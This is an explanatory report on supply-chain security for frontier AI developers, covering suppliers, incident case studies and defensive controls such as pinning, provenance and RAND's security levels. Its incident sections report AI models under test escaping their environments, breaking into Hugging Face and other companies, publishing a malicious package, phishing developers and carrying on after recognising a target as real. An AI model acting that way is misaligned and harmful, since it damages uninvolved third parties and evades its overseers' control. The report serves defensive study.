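# Supply-chain security for frontier AI: what developers, chip makers and cloud operators are each responsible for

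## Who supplies a frontier AI developer, and what can go wrong?

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its supply chain consists of everyone whose products or work go into such a model, from the factory that makes the chips to the people who label training data, and everyone who passes the finished model on to users. Supply-chain security aims to stop weaknesses and dangerous goods from passing along that chain. It covers two separate responsibilities, which are protecting AI systems from other people, for example by locking data centres, and protecting other people from AI systems, for example by checking who rents the machines.

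There is no agreed definition of the AI supply chain. In *Supply chain*, a June brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) counts all the physical and virtual resources needed to build and run models, including raw materials. She wants the US government to agree on a definition early, because one that is too broad dilutes priorities and one that is too narrow misses risks. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations instead, and links two of them wherever one supplies, finances or regulates the other. The map of organisations is more useful for questions of responsibility, because only a company can be held responsible when a chip fails.

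### From the chip to the user

Suppose a developer trains a new model on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre. Nvidia, the chip maker, designs and sells the chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. According to Nvidia's *Business*, the opening part of its annual report for fiscal year 2026, foundries (chip factories) such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. These suppliers also buy most of the raw materials. Nvidia can test whether the silicon it gets back performs as designed, but performance tests are much worse at finding additions to the design, such as a small circuit that stays idle until a particular signal arrives.

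Server builders then mount the chips in machines, together with processors, network cards and firmware, the low-level software that starts a device before its operating system loads. Distributors buy and resell the hardware. Both are among Nvidia's direct customers, so the company that buys a chip from Nvidia is often not the one that will run it, and Nvidia knows less about the buyers further down the chain. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, estimates that 76% of data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. That estimate was made for accounting purposes, and Nvidia may well know more about individual orders.

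A cloud operator installs the servers in a data centre and rents out their computing power. A developer that rents may never handle the chips. It can time its calculations and check the results, but it largely relies on the operator to tell it who enters the building, who repairs the machines and what firmware they run. The operator knows who pays and how much computing they use, but usually not what they use it for. Sometimes the supplier and the developer are the same company. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models.

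The developer's engineers build software with packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. Brackett notes that nearly every AI system, including commercial frontier models, depends on open-source packages from third parties. Model hubs such as Hugging Face similarly offer finished models and datasets. A downloader can check that a file arrived intact by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change, with the one the source published. But a match proves only that the file is the one its source published, so the hash will still match if someone tampered with the file before publication. Eight national cyber agencies, including New Zealand's NCSC, make this point in their joint guidance of March 2026, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*.

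Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the file. The agencies recommend formats that cannot hold executable code, and say that these rarely have significant downsides. Changing the file format does not protect against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it appears in the input. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so a tester who never enters the trigger sees nothing wrong. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) lists backdoors among the risks that may need new protections, while encryption and other existing tools are enough for many others.

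Data contractors such as Scale AI and Mercor supply training data and the people who label it. The developer can quarantine and filter a delivery, but can read only samples of it. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies consider poisoned data hard to detect in large datasets, especially when the tampering happened at the source. Contractors also learn something about what their customers are training, and their ownership can change. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, which had prepared training data for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected.

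Before a release, the developer may give an outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, access to the model to test it for dangerous abilities. The evaluator sends back a report, but it can judge only the version it receives, using the kind of access it is given. The developer has to trust the evaluator to guard that access.

The last company in the chain is the deploying business, which builds the model into a product. For example, IBM announced in August 2026 that it was embedding OpenAI's models in the platform its consultants use for clients. Someone who relies on an answer from that platform may be three contracts away from OpenAI. IBM can test the model on its own cases, but it will learn little about the training data that way. OpenAI may have no direct dealings with IBM's clients.

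### Three kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is a supplier's weakness that harms the developer. For example, an attacker takes over the account of someone who maintains a popular software package and adds a few lines of code that copy passwords. The developer's systems download the update as a matter of routine, and the attacker uses the stolen passwords to reach the servers that store the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's safeguards.

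Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026) that most live incidents hit package repositories and programmers' everyday tools, while manipulated weights are still mostly confined to research and conference demonstrations. Lee sells security products and draws on his own customer base. The eight agencies sound more worried. They report that hostile actors already poison training data, and that malicious model files keep appearing on sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model file with malicious code inside is ordinary malware rather than a case of altered weights, and the agencies name no frontier developer among the victims of poisoning. For now, an attack through a software package looks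 more likely than one through altered weights or poisoned data.

A developer's own system can harm others even when nobody attacks the developer. A chatbot might help a user plan a break-in. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, might break in itself, as OpenAI's prerelease models did in July 2026 when they got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face is a model hub, one of the parties developers rely on, so developers can endanger their suppliers as well as be endangered by them.

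Diversion happens when a legally sold product reaches a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. For example, a distributor sells servers to a company in a permitted country, and that company ships them to a buyer excluded by US export rules. This can happen without any fault in the chips or any hacking. The usual defence is know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier checks who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. These checks cover only the buyers the supplier knows about, and each resale makes the final user harder to identify. Brackett lists smuggling as one reason export controls have slowed China's AI industry but not stopped it. An excluded company may not need to obtain the chips at all, because it can try to rent them in someone else's data centre and use them over a network.

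These failures overlap. If a thief copies a model's weights by exploiting a supplier's weak security, the developer loses exclusive control of its most valuable property, and the thief can then use the model to attack others. Better security at the supplier would protect both the AI system and the people who might be attacked. Other measures protect only one of them. For example, a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still release a model that harms the public.

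### Why the chain is hard to secure

One reason is that there are few suppliers. Cen and colleagues gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract who deals with whom. Among companies, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of all documented ties, and for about 86% in chips and computing. When the researchers ranked organisations by how far upstream they supply others, TSMC came first. These figures are based on the number of reported dealings, not their monetary value, and Cen and colleagues expect market shares by revenue to be even more concentrated. The search started from 36 model providers, including Nvidia but not TSMC, so the method partly explains Nvidia's prominence in the data but doesn't favour TSMC in the same way.

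Frontier AI developers have few chip suppliers to choose from. This matters for security because a developer that dislikes a supplier's answers about security has few alternatives, and a single flaw in a widely used chip affects rival developers all at once. In Nvidia's quarterly results (Nvidia, 2026), chief executive Jensen Huang called the company the only platform present in every cloud and behind every frontier model. That is a seller's claim, and Nvidia's annual report lists Alphabet, Google's parent, and Amazon among the cloud companies that design competing hardware, but the security concerns hold even if Huang overstates Nvidia's position.

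A developer also has to trust its suppliers' suppliers. Vetting a cloud operator does not vet the company that built the operator's servers or the people who wrote their firmware. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, compares an attack on a package registry to swapping good bolts for defective ones in a reputable supplier's warehouse, so that everything built with them inherits the flaw. Attackers like this route because they can avoid a well-defended target and attack something it already trusts.

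Checking each supplier separately can still miss risks that arise when their products are combined. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and argues that risks from separate suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to deduce from the parts. For instance, an evaluator may approve a model that a cloud operator then runs in compressed form with another company's software, and the compressed version may behave differently from the one that passed. Brackett concludes that companies and governments must establish trust in the whole chain, but acknowledges that there is no meaningful consensus on what makes AI infrastructure or its suppliers trusted.

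Finally, buyers cannot inspect much of what they buy. Nobody can open a modern chip and see what it does, and small faults can have large effects. In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit in a chip's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The experiment shows how fragile a model is once somebody can tamper with that memory, but it is not evidence that factories ship sabotaged chips. Osborne also reports that counterfeit chips are entering distribution channels. The eight agencies, by contrast, think most hardware risks mirror those of conventional computers, with some additional openings for attackers in the drivers and firmware of AI chips. They advise buyers to follow existing practice, such as accepting only signed firmware.

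In place of inspection, a buyer can use attestation, a signed statement from a chip that proves its identity and what firmware and settings it is running. Attestation lets a developer check a machine it has never seen, but it cannot show that the chip's design is free of flaws. The signature depends on the root of trust, the component whose key and code the rest of the machine's security checks rely on. If an attacker controls the root of trust, all of those checks can pass even though the machine is compromised.

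Each of these parties can do its own part properly and still leave a gap. Widder and Nafus (2023), cited by Cen and colleagues, found in interviews that engineers tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control. The eight agencies warn that work with third parties can make it unclear who is responsible for what. An outsider can sometimes work this out after a failure, but the United States has dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which used to investigate major cyber incidents, and Brackett wants a successor.

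Each failure raises four questions: who could have prevented it, who would have noticed it, who must report it, and who pays. The answers can easily be different companies. In the stolen-weights example, the registry might have blocked the tampered package, the cloud operator might have seen an unusual amount of data leaving its systems, and the developer would explain the theft to a government and to its customers. Whether any of them owed the others more than that depends on contracts, the law, and what each could reasonably have known.

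## What have recent failures shown about who was responsible?

Since 2025, attackers have reached AI developers through software packages, an analytics vendor and a data contractor, and AI developers' own models have broken into companies that had no part in the developers' tests. Most of the public record comes from the companies involved. Their notices are good evidence for dates and admissions but weaker evidence on blame, since each company has an interest in who is blamed.

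### Failures that came from suppliers

In the Shai-Hulud attack of 2025, attackers compromised a handful of popular packages in a public software registry, and routine updates carried the malicious code into other people's software. RUSI says up to 25,000 projects were affected but names no AI developer among them. No one in such a chain is clearly accountable to the final victim. RUSI says of AI supply chains in general that end users may lack the contracts or visibility to press anyone upstream, and that suppliers can reasonably reply that they are only one link.

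A later attack did reach a frontier developer, OpenAI. Axios is a free code library that programs use to send requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March 2026, attackers took over the account of one of its lead maintainers and published malicious versions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. CPO Magazine reports that these versions stayed up for three hours. On 31 March, an automated OpenAI process downloaded and ran one of them. That process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps so that a user's computer can tell a real ChatGPT app from a fake.

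OpenAI says in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, but that it replaced the certificate anyway. The account takeover happened outside OpenAI, yet the company says the root cause was a mistake in its own settings. Its process identified a component by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by a fixed hash, and set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day waiting period would have kept out a version that was online for three hours.

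In May, a similar attack reached OpenAI through the package TanStack. The malware infected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also held signing certificates for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, which OpenAI had to replace. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun phasing in a minimum package age and other controls, but the two devices did not have them yet. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the new settings would have prevented the download. Because OpenAI already knew the weakness and the remedy, the second attack is harder to blame on a supplier than the first.

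In the breach of Mercor, a data contractor, the weakness passed through two suppliers. Attackers had compromised LiteLLM, an open-source project, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data, Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The LiteLLM and Axios attacks happened in the same month, but Datadog Security Labs judges with reasonable confidence that they were unrelated.

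Among Mercor's customers, Meta paused its work with the contractor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated, and said that the breach did not affect its users' data, Benzinga reports. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that by late April, people Mercor had hired had filed at least seven class actions alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. These workers had dealt with Mercor, not with the makers of LiteLLM, so Mercor was the obvious company to sue regardless of who was originally at fault.

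OpenAI separated its own responsibility from a supplier's more firmly after a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed use of OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November 2025 and traced it to a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI gives the date as 9 November. The attacker exported names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November. OpenAI informed the public the next day.

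OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that the incident was not a breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise security requirements for all its vendors. Mixpanel controlled the systems that failed and was responsible for most of the delay. But OpenAI had chosen to let an analytics firm hold its users' names and email addresses, and it did not discuss whether the firm needed them.

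Evaluators can also be a weak point in the supply chain. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, holds credentials and sometimes confidential information from the developers it works with. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models from a server that one of its researchers had set up. METR (2026) later disclosed that the attackers used up about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Nobody at METR noticed, partly because heavy use is normal there and partly because the developer had granted the credits for free. METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key, and providing that option was presumably the developer's responsibility.

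Two months later, other attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models. One public tool had a flaw at the time that could have exposed some sensitive model data, which METR had accidentally put in the wrong database. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it. METR treated both incidents as its own near-misses. It hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and added spending alerts where it could. It told the developer about the stolen key during its response, but the public learned of it only on 31 August.

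Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, through a third-party provider.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 the harm went in the other direction, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download. OpenAI (2026) added in an update on 28 July that the models had also used four accounts on other services.

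Several parties controlled something that failed. The package software in OpenAI's test environment came from another company and had previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users had left credentials exposed on the internet. But only OpenAI decided to run these models with fewer safeguards, and only OpenAI could have called off the tests.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, announced it on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. Unusual activity inside OpenAI's network set off the company's own alarm three days later, and on 20 July its investigators linked that activity to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's talk at a security conference that the company realised its own models were behind the attack when it asked Hugging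 Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after its agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI could have discovered the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. After an outage on 4 July, the security team fixed some of the weaknesses and let the tests resume, but the leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI controlled the tests and already had the decisive information, so it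 did not need a supplier to pass it on.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), from the news outlet Axios (unrelated to the software package), says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Fortune (2026) reports that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident separately, but that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June.

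OpenAI accepted the blame and wrote that "this incident should never have occurred". It paused part of its training of models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires the monitoring system for all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage.

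Hugging Face also had to close the route that the agents had used, rebuild the affected machines and arrange for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them, because investigating an attack involves submitting much the same material as carrying one out. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted defenders. A developer that restricts its models to protect the public may therefore need to arrange exceptions for victims in advance.

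OpenAI took longer to report access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes a review, begun a week earlier, of 141,006 test runs. Within a day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. All three involved a test environment from Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv with about 35 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. Anthropic had told the models that they were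 in a simulation and had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure. In a third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

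Both companies controlled part of what failed. Irregular hosted the environment, while Anthropic wrote the instructions and could read the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or monitored the logs more closely. Neither noticed anything for about three months. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and tried to reach the three organisations the same day. The two it reached had not noticed anything either. In a letter, the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This inference is reasonable, because Anthropic began looking only after a competitor's announcement.

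Irregular had the same problem with other customers. It told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, and promised a full account once it had established the facts. Google confirmed only in mid-September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the staggered announcements made a single supplier's fault look like four developers losing control of their models. The victims may have found out sooner than the public, since Irregular says it made sure affected parties were told.

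Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to an oversight by the company's own staff. They had invented a company name for one test, checked it, and missed that it matched a real website. Internet access was on by mistake, so some models attacked the real site. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run, and that they are hard to spot in logs full of simulated attacks. It also says that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. If so, developers create some of the pressure that leads to mistakes.

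One security executive told The Record that the post was "full of excuses". In the same article, a professor objected to Irregular's assurance that it had no evidence of any customer's systems being breached, because the systems that the models entered belonged to third parties. Irregular also says that the problem originated in a single test scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. The matching name explains only the first incident, and the open connection has to explain the other two.

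The developers divided the blame in different ways. Meta named Irregular in its explanation, and OpenAI described a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but also that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The second claim now looks doubtful, because Opus 4.7 had identified the target as real in all four of its runs and carried on. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. An evaluator is responsible for its network settings, but it has little influence over how a model behaves once the model has identified its target as a real company.

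The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had similar trouble in late July, even though it had given the models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's Mythos 5 posed as invented people online, slipped harmful code into a real software project and targeted the project's developers with phishing emails, The Record reports. An OpenAI model was responsible for two of the 19 incidents, both less serious. The institute had named some systems as off limits but had not told the models how they could use the open internet, and it acknowledged that this may have been a cause.

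The institute's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That is far better than three months, although the institute had the advantage of knowing that its models were online. The institute still took another six days to tell OpenAI.

These incidents changed how both developers work. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has since resumed testing with new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and incident reporting with its testers, and Irregular plans to document each test's setup with its customers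 and recheck invented names before every run. It is strange that such agreements were not already standard for tests of how well a model can break into systems.

The table compares the best-documented cases.

| Case | Who controlled the part that failed | Who noticed | How long until others heard | What changed | Where the blame went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Mixpanel; OpenAI chose what data to share | Mixpanel | About 17 days to the public notice | OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and tightened vendor reviews | OpenAI put it on Mixpanel |
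| Axios package, March 2026 | The package's maintainer; OpenAI for its own settings | The Axios project found the malicious versions | 10 days to OpenAI's public notice | New certificate, stricter package settings | OpenAI named its own misconfiguration |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | LiteLLM, then Mercor | Not public | Mercor confirmed it in early April | Meta paused work with Mercor | Workers sued Mercor |
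| Stolen METR key, March 2026 | METR; probably also the developer that issued the key | METR, after three weeks of misuse | METR told the developer during its response and the public in August | Security lead, spending alerts | METR treated it as its own near-miss |
| TanStack package, May 2026 | The package's suppliers; OpenAI for its own devices | OpenAI | Public notice on 13 May; start date not given | New certificates for all apps | OpenAI admitted that two devices lacked the new controls |
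| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, with flaws at its software supplier and at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 10 days until OpenAI came forward | Training pause, mandatory monitoring | OpenAI accepted it |
| Irregular's tests, from April 2026 | Irregular and its customers | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest victim; Google went public about seven weeks after Irregular's warning | Training pause at Anthropic, new rules for testers | Irregular admitted an oversight; Anthropic took responsibility for the fixes |
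| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | The institute, which allowed internet access | The institute, after three days | Six more days until OpenAI heard | OpenAI began reviewing outside tests | The institute named its unclear instructions as a possible cause |

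## How do frontier developers secure what they get from others?

A developer cannot fix its suppliers' security, but it can check what they deliver and limit the damage from a bad delivery. Anthropic (2026) keeps a fairly detailed list of such controls on its policy page. The list dates from October 2024, and Anthropic calls it non-binding, but it wrote at the time that many of the measures were already in place.

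### Checking what comes in

The basic control is an inventory of software components, often called a software bill of materials. It lists the packages in a program, including the packages they depend on, with version numbers. Anthropic planned to build its inventory by automated scanning. When news of a malicious package breaks, the security team can search the inventory for affected machines instead of asking every engineer. Cybersecurity News reports that the G7 governments have released guidance on such inventories for AI. However, an inventory doesn't block malicious packages, and it omits any package the scan missed.

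Pinning blocks some attacks. A pinned program uses one exact version of a package, identified by its hash, instead of the newest one, so a malicious update reaches the developer only when an engineer changes the pin. OpenAI's process lacked this protection in the Axios attack. But pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to update the pins regularly, and each update could bring in malicious code. Requiring new packages to reach a minimum age before use helps if other people discover the malware quickly, but does little against an attacker who is willing to wait.

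A publisher signs a package with a secret key, and the downloader checks the signature with the matching public key to confirm who released it. But an attacker who controls the publisher's account or key can often produce a valid signature. Anthropic therefore planned to require provenance metadata, a record of which source code and which build system produced the file. Anthropic mentions SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry scheme that grades how well a build process resists tampering. Provenance exposes an attacker who uploads an altered file from a private computer, but not one who slips malicious lines into the project's source code, because the record will still be accurate.

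The developer also has to protect its own build system, which turns source code and packages into finished programs. In an isolated build, each job runs on a fresh machine with no internet access, no unnecessary passwords and no access to the signing key. This limits what malware can steal if it runs during installation, and keeps it from sending stolen data over the internet. However, isolation does not remove malicious code from the package. If that code stays inactive during the build, it ends up in the finished program, which the developer then signs with its own key.

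Developers can sign models and datasets in the same way, but the same weakness applies because a signature cannot show whether the supplier's data was poisoned before signing. MITRE, an American research nonprofit, says in its *SAFE-AI Full Report* that most organisations run other people's models with little or no means of determining the risks. The Atlantic Council divides AI data into seven components, including training data, weights and the interfaces through which programs reach a model, and recommends checking which existing security practices fit each one. Those practices do not cover poisoning well, because stopping it requires filters that can recognise bad data.

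*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes holding all outside data in a separate staging area until automated detection and human review are complete. It acknowledges that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that a solution depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

The Atlantic Council also advises developers to "know your supplier", which means examining the company as well as the product. A developer should find out whether each supplier handles both ordinary security risks and those specific to AI. Buyers should draw on the eight cyber agencies' joint guidance when deciding what to ask and require of vendors, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

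Vendor assessment can expose careless suppliers, but it is much less useful against a sudden compromise at a careful one, and it often covers only direct suppliers. Mercor's customers could have examined Mercor closely and still overlooked LiteLLM. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to extend their security requirements to subcontractors through contracts, and to investigate suppliers two or three steps away. That could work for server builders and data contractors. It would probably not work for a free package maintained by volunteers, because nobody has a contract with them.

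### Limiting what a supplier can reach

Once a supplier's staff or software are inside a developer's systems, the developer has to rely on limiting what they can access. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* recommends basic practices such as giving people and programs only the access their task requires and avoiding permanent credentials. For example, a data labeler needs only the items they are labeling, and an evaluator can run many tests without access to the weights.

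The Forum also recommends clear rules of use for outsiders who test a model. METR's stolen key worked for three weeks, and a spending limit or an expiry date would have helped where rules alone would not. Narrow access reduces what a compromised contractor can lose, but it cannot protect the data the contractor needs for its work.

Developers also require at least two people to approve access to the weights. The Forum calls this quorum-based access and recommends it for any security-critical task. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, employees must give a reason, use a hardware security key and obtain approval, and their access is temporary. A single stolen account or bribed employee is then not enough to gain access. But the approvers judge a person's request, and they may know nothing about the packages in the program that person wants to run.

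As a last barrier, a developer can limit outgoing data by blocking all connections from a cluster except to approved destinations and capping the speed of those that remain. The cap slows theft because model weights are large. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, says that frontier models take up terabytes. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about six months at one megabit per second.

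These caps don't protect small secrets such as passwords, which can pass through even a slow connection in a fraction of a second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about the caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate use.

### A tampered package in a training cluster

Suppose a training cluster uses an open-source package to load data. An attacker takes over the maintainer's account and publishes a new version that steals any passwords it finds. Once it runs on a machine that can access model weights, it also tries to send the weights to the attacker.

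Pinning a software dependency to a specific version protects the developer when an attacker publishes a malicious update, because the build system keeps installing the old version. If somebody discovers the malware within hours, as happened with Axios, the registry can remove it and end the attack.

But perhaps nobody discovers it, and ten days later an engineer updates the pin to get a bug fix. By then the package is old enough to pass a minimum-age rule. The signature is valid because the attacker published from the maintainer's account. A provenance check catches the package if the attacker uploaded it by hand, but not if the malicious code went through the project's normal build. A scanner may catch it if the code resembles known malware. An engineer who reads the changed lines might also notice the malicious code, but few teams have time to read every change.

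During the build, the malware searches for passwords and tries to contact the attacker. In an isolated build, it finds nothing useful and the connection fails. If someone is watching the log of blocked connections, the developer catches the attack before the package reaches the cluster. If a more careful attacker keeps the code inactive until training begins, the build system signs the finished program with the malware inside, and even a cluster that runs only signed code accepts it.

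The malware runs inside a training run that two people have already approved, so it can read the weights without further approval. If it opens a decoy, such as the fake model weights that Anthropic planned to plant in its systems, the security team gets an alarm within minutes. If it avoids the decoys and tries to send the weights out, a cluster that allows only approved destinations blocks the transfer on the first day of the run. If it hides the data in traffic to an approved destination, a limit on transfer speed gives the team weeks or months to notice. The team can then use the inventory to find which other machines ran the package and which passwords the developer has to replace.

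In this example, the pin and the blocked connection provide most of the protection. Limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't help if the attacker wanted to damage the model instead of stealing it, because malware that alters the training data as it loads doesn't need to send anything out. The developer would have to find the damage in the model's behaviour, possibly after release.

### RAND's five security levels

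How many of these controls a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 study introduced the security levels that much of the field now uses. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against.

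| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it requires of suppliers and their products |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | A check of a program's reputation before use |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | A review of vendors' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and malicious insiders | A software inventory, security-minded hardware purchases, and a supply chain about as secure as the developer itself |
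| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Only approved applications, SLSA Level 3 for all software, and source-code audits for the hardware in devices |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

Each level includes everything below it. At SL1, suppliers mostly help, because a developer gains many protections just by using a modern cloud. From SL3 upwards, the developer must assume that an attacker may already have some access. At SL3, RAND wants the developer to monitor and secure the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one supplier's failure does not expose the weights.

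The upper levels would change what a developer can buy. SLSA Level 3 requires a hardened build system, which would rule out any package whose maintainers do not use one. At SL5, a developer that does not design its own chips would have to decide whether its chip maker counts as extremely reliable. The small number of chip makers would put the developer under strong pressure to say yes.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. Estimates of the feasibility of supply-chain attacks also varied widely, so the upper rows of the table reflect informed judgement more than measurement.

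RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights, not poisoned training data or other sabotage, so a developer could meet SL4 and still train on a poisoned dataset. RAND also didn't intend the levels to be a complete standard or a compliance test. A company that describes its security as in line with SL4 is making its own assessment unless someone else has checked.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the methods and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 ways to steal them and defines a separate set of five security levels. A thief can learn some of these insights from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Capping outgoing data does not prevent this, so it is more important to limit what contractors and vendors learn.

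### A draft standard for the highest level

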